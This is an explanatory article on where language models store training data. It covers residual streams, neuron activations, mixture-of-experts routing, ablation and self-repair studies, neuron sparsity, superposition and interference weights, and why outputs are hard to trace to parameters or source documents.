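# Locating stored data in the parameters of large language models and tracing outputs to training data

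## What does it mean for a language model to store data?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what the model computes and stay fixed while people use it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can answer questions about things that appeared in their training text and sometimes repeat passages of it word for word, so the parameters must hold some information from that text. According to *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorise, all the information a model has about its training data must be in its weights in some form.

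Data stored in a language model is hard to locate because of the form it takes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion weights. Anyone can download and read all of these weights, but nobody can identify which ones hold a given sentence. Following a short text through the model helps show why.

### The path of one token

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table supplies a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which is a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both compute a new vector for every token and add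 it to the vector already there:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. The numbers in the stream are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, whereas the parameters stay the same. The prompt supplies the word "France", but the link from France to Paris has to come from the parameters.

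Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention module has several heads, and each head uses matrices of parameters to compute a query, a key and a value vector for every token from the stream. To update the final token, "is", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive shares that add up to one, and the shares set how much of each token's value goes into the head's output. A head that gives "France" a large share carries information about France to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

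The MLP works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, list the retrieval of facts among the things MLPs often do. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and in many recent models each neuron follows a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced under the name SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) counts Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. The neuron computes one number, its activation *a*:

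*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the residual stream at that token after rescaling, and *g* and *u* are fixed vectors of the same length. Each dot product measures how far the stream points in one direction. The neuron then adds *a* times a third fixed vector, *w*, to the stream. If *g*·*x* is 3 and *u*·*x* is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7*w*. If *u*·*x* is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts 5.7*w*. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) stresses this possibility because older neuron designs lacked it. If *g*·*x* is −5, the gate is nearly shut and the neuron adds almost nothing. In a model whose stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a neuron's three vectors have 12,288 parameters in total.

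Most neurons don't have a function as simple as adding "Paris" whenever the stream contains "capital" and "France". This is partly because of superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as a softmax over the resulting scores, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, often partly at random, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

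Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. At best, this model stores an approximation of how often each token follows each other token in the training text, for example "Obama" after "Barack". The score for that pair is the dot product of the embedding of "Barack" with the unembedding row of "Obama". But every number in the embedding of "Barack" is also used to score every other token that might follow it, and every number in the unembedding row of "Obama" is also used to score "Obama" after every other token. So even in one of the simplest possible language models, no parameter is used only for this pair.

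Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with several parallel ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token through only a few of them. In Mixtral 8x7B, the worked example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the router picks two of eight experts, so each token uses about 13 billion of the 47 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion per token, about 3 percent. An expert need not match a subject, because the router chooses token by token, and in the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity alone. DeepSeek-V4 also widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers, so the simple running sum describes it only roughly.

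### How training changes the weights

Training starts from random parameters. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, gives probabilities for the next token. The loss measures the prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69.

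The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

It repeats this for many batches of text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro this way on 33 trillion tokens, with a more elaborate rule for the step. Later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, change the same weights again.

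Training on one sentence changes a great many parameters. For the neuron above, the gradient with respect to *w* equals the activation *a* times the gradient at the residual stream. It is therefore zero only if *a* is zero or the stream at that point has no effect on the loss, and SiLU is almost never exactly zero. In a model without experts, a sentence about Paris slightly changes nearly every neuron, including neurons that have little to do with France. In a mixture-of-experts model, it changes the experts that the router selected and all the shared parts.

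After training, each parameter equals its starting value plus the sum of all its steps. The individual steps cannot be recovered from the sum alone. Each step also depended on the earlier ones, because the program computed each gradient at parameter values that all the earlier documents had already influenced. Later text can also undo the effect of earlier text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless they are repeated, and that the researchers who observed this suspect that later updates overwrite them.

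A developer can keep a list, outside the model, of which documents were used in each training step, but the list doesn't show what any document contributed to the finished weights. Measuring that contribution exactly would require retraining the model without the document and comparing the two models. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) calls this intractable for any interesting number of documents, so it uses influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the result without retraining.

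A database keeps a fact such as "capital of France: Paris" in one row, at an address. A query finds the row by its key, and an administrator can delete it without changing the others. Another column can record who entered the fact and when. A model's weights have no such rows or columns. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, draw the same contrast for copyright lawyers. They write that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, and that where a model has memorised a work, those relationships are strong enough that it could often generate the work.

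A text can be stored in a model even if it has no address there. The economist Tyler Cowen once suggested something close to the opposite, joking that if one measures a toothpick in the right way and converts the result to binary, one can read today's *New York Times* off it, so by the newspaper's logic the toothpick company infringes copyright too. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) reply in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model, unlike a neutral tool, encodes features of its training data. This seems right, because the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole article, whereas a one-sentence prompt is too short to contain the hundreds of words that follow it, so those words must come from the weights.

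An experiment in *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) also supports this. The researchers generated documents about invented events and trained existing models further on text that included some of these documents, which made up 5 percent of it. When prompted to complete the last 50 tokens of each document, the models learned to reproduce the endings of those in the training set. They almost never did so before this training, or at any point for similar documents that the researchers had held back. The prompts were of the same kind in both cases, but the models had trained on the documents only in the first.

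### Passages, facts and skills

"Stored data" covers several things, including verbatim memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorised when one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Their example comes from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Given the opening of an article about New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 continued it for several paragraphs with only scattered changes, such as omitting "signature" from "its signature yellow cabs".

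A fact is a specific piece of information that can be worded in many ways. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Paris is the capital of France". A model that has stored this fact can express it in a phrasing that no training document used. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the conditions for learning facts and for memorising text verbatim may differ. Their models improved least at answering questions when trained on structured lists of invented facts, and improved more when trained on varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. Some of the results left open whether the models had learned the individual facts or the general character of the fiction. A correct answer is weaker evidence of storage than a recited page because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the model may have inferred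 the answer from other facts.

Language models also learn general skills, such as arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues asked a model with 7 billion parameters to work out (7 − 4) × 7, and it subtracted, then multiplied, to get 21. To do this, a model needs a procedure, but it doesn't need to have seen the same problem in training. When they estimated which training documents had influenced the model's answers, they found that the same documents tended to influence many arithmetic problems of one type, while the influential documents were mostly different for each factual question.

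Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly distinguished memorisation from generalisation. Arithmetic, for example, is hard to classify. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components of a model's weights that recitation seemed to depend on, the model also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, while its logical reasoning remained largely intact. This need not contradict Ruis and colleagues, because a model can learn a procedure from many documents and still use narrow, specialised parts of its weights to carry it out.

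### Use, location and origin

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Someone who wants to know where the answer came from might mean any of three questions:

- **Use:** which parameters affected this output while the model computed it?
- **Location:** which parameters hold the fact, so that changing them would remove it and leave the rest alone?
- **Origin:** which training documents caused the model to give this answer?

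An experimenter can test whether a model uses a neuron by switching it off and watching the probability of "Paris". Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The neuron clearly mattered, but it might help with capital cities in general, in which case the probabilities of "Rome" and "Madrid" would also fall when those are the answers, and the neuron wouldn't hold this fact in particular. Similarly, every output depends on the unembedding matrix, but that doesn't mean the matrix holds everything the model knows. The test can also miss other parameters that might hold the fact. Barez and colleagues warn that an MLP identified as retrieving knowledge about Paris may be only one of several mechanisms working together. Other parameters might supply the same fact when the question is in French, and in a mixture-of-experts model they might belong to an expert that this prompt didn't activate.

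Even if someone found exactly the parameters that hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the values of those parameters would still be sums of updates from the whole of training. Thousands of encyclopaedia entries, schoolbooks and travel pages contain this fact, and the sums don't separate one document's contribution from another's. It may well be that no single document was necessary for the model to learn it.

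Knowing which training document a fact came from does not reveal where the model stores it either. If only one training document names the mayor of an obscure village, and a model retrained without that document can no longer name the mayor, then the origin of the fact is as certain as it could be. But comparing the two models' weights would not show where the name was stored, because removing the document also changes every later step of training, so the weights differ nearly everywhere.

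Finding a web page that names the mayor would prove even less. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a source that supports an output from a training source that influenced the model to produce it, and notes that researchers use "attribution" for both. A page published after training ended can support the answer without having influenced it.

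The research literature uses a division that only partly matches this one. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to the words of the prompt, to training data and to components of the model, and shows that much the same mathematics applies to all three. Data attribution corresponds to the question of origin. Component attribution measures how much each part of the model contributes to an output, so it corresponds to the question of use, but a high score is easily mistaken for evidence that the part stores the data.

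## Which parameters does a model use for a given output?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record the whole calculation behind an output. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a program can save every activation in every layer, change any of them and rerun the rest of the calculation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that, unlike in most causal research, researchers know the complete causal model, down to individual parameters, and can read every variable at once. The difficulty is that there are so many parameters and they have no obvious meaning. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* likewise says that researchers understand the arithmetic of each neuron exactly, but not why all this arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

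A recording therefore shows which parameters took part in the calculation, but not which of them mattered. In a dense model, which has a single MLP in each layer instead of a set of experts, nearly all of them took part. The main exceptions are the rows of the embedding table for tokens that aren't in the text. Every token passes through every attention head and every neuron, and the neurons hardly ever compute exactly zero. In many older models they often did, because they used ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compares ReLU with SiLU, a newer choice, in models with 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that 94.8 percent of activations were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002 percent with SiLU. The software in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) speeds up ReLU models by skipping the zeros, but it doesn't speed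 up SiLU models in this way.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the recording also contains the router's choices, so it rules out every expert the router did not choose. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro can use many more parameters over a long answer than the 49 billion it uses for one token.

### Three meanings of "active"

When researchers say that a neuron was active, they can mean that the model computed its activation, that the activation was large, or that the output would have been different without the neuron. A neuron with an activation of 0.001 is probably active only in the first sense.

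*Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) calls neurons with large activations "active". In Meta's Llama 2, about 70 percent of the inputs to SiLU were negative, which made the outputs small, and the paper counts the remaining 30 percent or so of neurons as active. But this count depends only on the gate, SiLU(*g*·*x*), while the activation also depends on *u*·*x*. If *g*·*x* is −1, the gate is only −0.27, but if *u*·*x* is 10, the activation is still −2.7. If *g*·*x* is 3, the gate is 2.86, but if *u*·*x* is 0.1, the activation is only 0.29.

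Even the full activation can mislead, because a small activation counts for more if the neuron's output vector *w* is long. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router also multiplies the output of each selected expert by a routing weight. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore measure a neuron's contribution to one token as a product:

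size of contribution = routing weight × size of activation × length of *w*

In an expert with a routing weight of 0.5, a neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.5 (0.5 × 5 × 0.2). A second neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 2 contributes 1 (0.5 × 1 × 2). The first neuron contributes half as much as the second, even though its activation is five times larger.

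Zhou and colleagues used this measure to test how well the router's choice of experts predicts which neurons matter. They ran six models on nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and picked the 6.25 percent of expert neurons in each layer that contributed most to each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different groups and about 6 percent expected by chance. The neurons were concentrated in certain experts, and the router tended to send a subject's tokens to the experts that held a disproportionate number of that subject's neurons. But the same experts also held neurons that mattered for other subjects. The router's choice of an expert for a medical question is therefore some evidence of where the relevant neurons are, but most of that expert's neurons may have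 contributed little to the answer.

A neuron can make a large contribution without affecting the output, because later layers may not use the contribution or another neuron may cancel it. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the neuron and see whether the output changes.

### What happens when a component is removed

In an ablation test, researchers replace the output of a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on another text, and then run the rest of the model's calculation.

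Redundancy can make removal experiments misleading. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score of "Paris", and the strongest rival, "Lyon", has a score of 2. "Paris" wins by 6 to 2. With one neuron removed, it still wins by 3 to 2, so an experimenter who removes one neuron at a time and looks only at the answer will conclude that neither matters. With both removed, "Lyon" wins by 2 to 0. The probability of "Paris" is more informative. If these were the only two candidates, it would be 0.98 with both neurons, 0.73 with one and 0.12 with neither.

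In a real model, even the scores may barely change when components that contribute to an output are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. Normally, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the other. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. When Gong and colleagues also removed these backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

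The two neurons in the "Paris" example both contribute all the time, so measuring what each one writes would reveal them. But a backup head may write very little until the other heads are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that examining components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measured the effect of removing each head, once with the three original heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. However, their method requires knowing which heads to remove before testing the others. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage when absent,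 the figure fell to about 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, also happens when models recall facts. McGrath and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's attention output at a time. For the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model made up for about 70 percent of the loss in the leading answer's score. Some of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from MLPs near the end of the model, which normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less once the removed attention layer no longer raised it.

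Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single heads, both on ordinary text and on chosen prompts. They compared the fall in the correct token's score with the amount the head itself had been adding. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair made up the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score went up. Perhaps 30 percent of the effect came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the unembedding. This step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left, including the other contributions to the correct answer, without any other component taking over the head's function.

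Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage and that it has a single clear explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the earlier one adds. The net effect is 1.5. If an experimenter removes the earlier neuron, the later one follows the same rule and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3, as though something had compensated.

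To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the lead that the correct verdict had over the wrong one. They changed the core's signal in steps and measured how much certain later components contributed to the verdict. If those components were backups that switch on in an emergency, their contributions should have stayed level at first and then risen. Instead they followed a straight line:

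contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when it has no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning they worked against the core, but less so as its signal weakened.

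The scale also shows a problem with setting activations to zero. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 3. Setting the activation to zero (λ = −3) moves it further toward "false" than the false statement does, instead of removing the signal. Replacing the activation with an average avoids this problem overall, but not for every prompt.

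The study doesn't show that all self-repair works this way, because it covers only one task, reads the verdict at a single token, and uses components chosen for writing recognisable words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the Mary and John circuit also followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the signal. This fits poorly with the idea of dormant backups. Under either account, an ablation can lower a score by much less than the component was adding before.

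Something similar seems to hold for facts and neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Removing thousands of neurons at once gets around part of the redundancy problem, because the removed neurons cannot compensate for one another. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the selected experts. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from about 0.135 to 0.128.

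This is good evidence that the strongest few activations, together with the rest of the model, are nearly enough to produce its usual predictions. It doesn't show that all the neurons kept were necessary. And because the loss is an average, it could hide serious damage to something rare, which is a real limitation for someone looking for one particular stored item. Suppose one token in a thousand is an obscure name, and its loss jumps from 2 to 10, so that the model can barely predict it anymore. The average loss rises by only 0.008, or 0.4 percent, well within the 2.9 percent.

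The result also does not mean that a developer could permanently delete 92 percent of the neurons, since a neuron that contributes little on one token may contribute a lot on the next. Zhou and colleagues tested permanent deletion in six models, including this one. After they deleted the quarter of expert neurons that contributed least, the models kept 91 to 98 percent of their performance on average.

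Tigges and colleagues also studied what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", each a distinct function of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare "Tornado" mode. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The low activations matter because neurons can subtract from the stream as well as add to it.

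AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. To test the descriptions, the researchers had another model use only a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because the description "Colorado" would be enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a random web page, but might not be enough to distinguish it from a passage about Utah.

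In the harder task of simulation, the model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was strongly active. These predictions could undo 73 percent of what the researchers considered the maximum restorable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was restorable, the predictions would recover about 0.058. Such a description captures much of what the neuron does when it is strongly active, but less of what it does when it is weakly active. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

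In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that preceded the Goodfire paper, Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job varies with the threshold for counting weak activations. That share also depends on the text used to test the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used, and asked for the same tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

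A more direct challenge came from a group that publishes as inneratom-ai. The sparsity figures from Goodfire all came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within it. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. The count, which covers all layers, rose in the other families too:

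| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that a model's predictions depend on a minority of its activations, and suggests that this minority becomes proportionally smaller as models grow. But the number of neurons involved rises, so explaining a single token neuron by neuron is harder in larger models. Both figures also depend on how the neurons are ranked. Tigges and colleagues kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and ranking them by contribution, as Zhou and colleagues did, might require fewer neurons.

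The share also depends on which neurons are counted. In Goodfire's test, the model kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had selected in each layer, or 7.8 percent. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing, and the test kept all of its neurons. Counting those as well, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18 percent of the neurons that took part. That would fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, which would bring the total to 832 out of 4,608. When they ranked all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed 12 percent, which is about one and a half times the original figure but still a small minority.

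*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models. It also notes that the router sends each expert only a restricted, related set of tokens, which could make a neuron look more specialised than it is. To check this in two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the grouping. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over.

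At 12,288 parameters per neuron, as in the earlier example, 286,000 neurons would have 3.5 billion parameters, all for one token. Far fewer neurons can account for a narrower behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verb agree with the subject. Those neurons only have to account for a choice such as "is" or "are", whereas the 286,000 have to keep the model's predictions about every possible next token nearly intact.

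## Why is it hard to read the meaning of the weights?

Even with a complete list of the neurons that mattered for one token, we would not know what their weights mean. Suppose the 17th number in a neuron's output vector *w* is 0.3. The neuron then adds 0.3 times its activation to the 17th number in the residual stream, but that number has no fixed meaning either. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This rotation would change nearly every weight in the model.

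Neurons look more promising than single weights. Each neuron applies SiLU to its own dot product, so rotating neurons into one another would change the calculation. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could label them all and read their vectors as connections between labelled parts. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

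### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed what became the leading explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their account, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. It can do this if the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

The smallest case has two hidden units and three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the network cannot keep all three features fully separate. The fairest compromise is to put them 120 degrees apart:

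| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. To read the features back, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with each feature's direction, then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If only A is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the stored vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every output is 0.

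How often superposition causes errors depends on how sparse the features are. If A, B and C are each present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of one another, two or more coincide in about 0.03 percent of inputs, and the network that uses superposition is wrong only on those. A network that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would be wrong on 1 percent of inputs, about 34 times as many. If each feature were present half the time, both networks would be wrong on half of all inputs, and superposition would have no advantage by this measure.

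Each hidden unit represents more than one feature, so although the network stores B, removing a unit cannot delete B alone. Unit 1 is at 1 for A and at −0.5 for both B and C, while unit 2 is at 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Switching off unit 1 would erase A and leave B readable at 0.75. Switching off unit 2 would make B and C indistinguishable, with both read as 0.25 whenever either was present.

Larger models have much more room. A stream of 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly so. Two directions chosen at random typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. With 100 other features present, much of their interference with any one feature would cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.16, which is tolerable for a feature with a strength of 1.

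All of this assumes that a feature is a direction, and that a longer vector in that direction means more of the same feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence that this does not always hold. Hewitt studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different lengths, and two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Because he trained the vectors to have these effects, the result shows that such directions exist, but not that a model's own features usually behave this way. Hewitt acknowledges that treating features as directions often works well in practice, but a list of directions may not cover everything a model represents.

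### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is one of the possible explanations for it.

A network with two features and two neurons doesn't need superposition, but its neurons can still look polysemantic. If the first neuron computes A + B and the second computes A − B, both respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere. Adding the two activations gives 2A, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2B, so researchers could recover the features perfectly by choosing better axes. No choice of axes helps in the triangle, because it has three features and only two dimensions.

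A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the right concept. To someone who had never heard of mammals, a neuron that responded to whales, bats and horses would seem to combine three unrelated things. This matters for the evidence from real models, because people judge whether things are "seemingly unrelated" by looking at examples.

### From activations to weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights readable, because the features would still have to interact through the same narrow stream. Researchers describe the connections between features with virtual weights. If an earlier neuron writes the vector *w* to the stream and a later neuron reads from it with the vector *g*, the virtual weight between them is the dot product *g*·*w*, which measures how strongly the first neuron directly affects the second. The model's file doesn't contain this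 number, but anyone can calculate it from the two vectors.

Almost every pair of components has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. In the triangle, suppose each feature should pass its signal to one matching output. The three intended connections have a strength of 1, and the six connections to the wrong outputs have a strength of −0.5. These six exist only because the three features share two dimensions.

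On a single prompt, researchers can see which connections carried a signal. But a table of all the weights includes many connections, some of them large, that carry no signal on any real text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central problem for anyone who wants to explain a model in general.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified specific interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and its stream is 256 numbers wide. As with "Barack" and "Obama" in a model with no layers, part of the score for each next token is the dot product of the current token's embedding with the next token's unembedding row. The dot products for all 16.8 million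 token pairs come from only 2.1 million embedding and unembedding parameters.

The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated every virtual weight between the tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

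One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Someone who relied on the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned a connection between "IN" and "utions".

To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight that leads directly to an output token, they estimate it as:

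effectiveness = ½ × average of (source activation × virtual weight)² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the output token. Suppose one token has a virtual weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of 0.00001, and a virtual weight of 1 to a continuation with a probability of 0.2. When the token appears with a source activation of 1, the first weight scores 0.00002 and the second 0.08. The smaller weight is 4,000 times as effective, because making an almost impossible continuation more likely hardly changes the model's output.

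A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove it. If the loss falls, the weight was harmful. This score is closer to what researchers want to know, but it is quick to compute only for weights that lead directly to an output token. Because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, estimating its average effect takes a lot of text.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. A feature for the ends of French and other European words had the same problem, as its largest weights led to tokens in Arabic script. But the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and led to pieces of Chinese characters.

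The model had both helpful and harmful weights of every size. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Less effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness alone could not separate the two.

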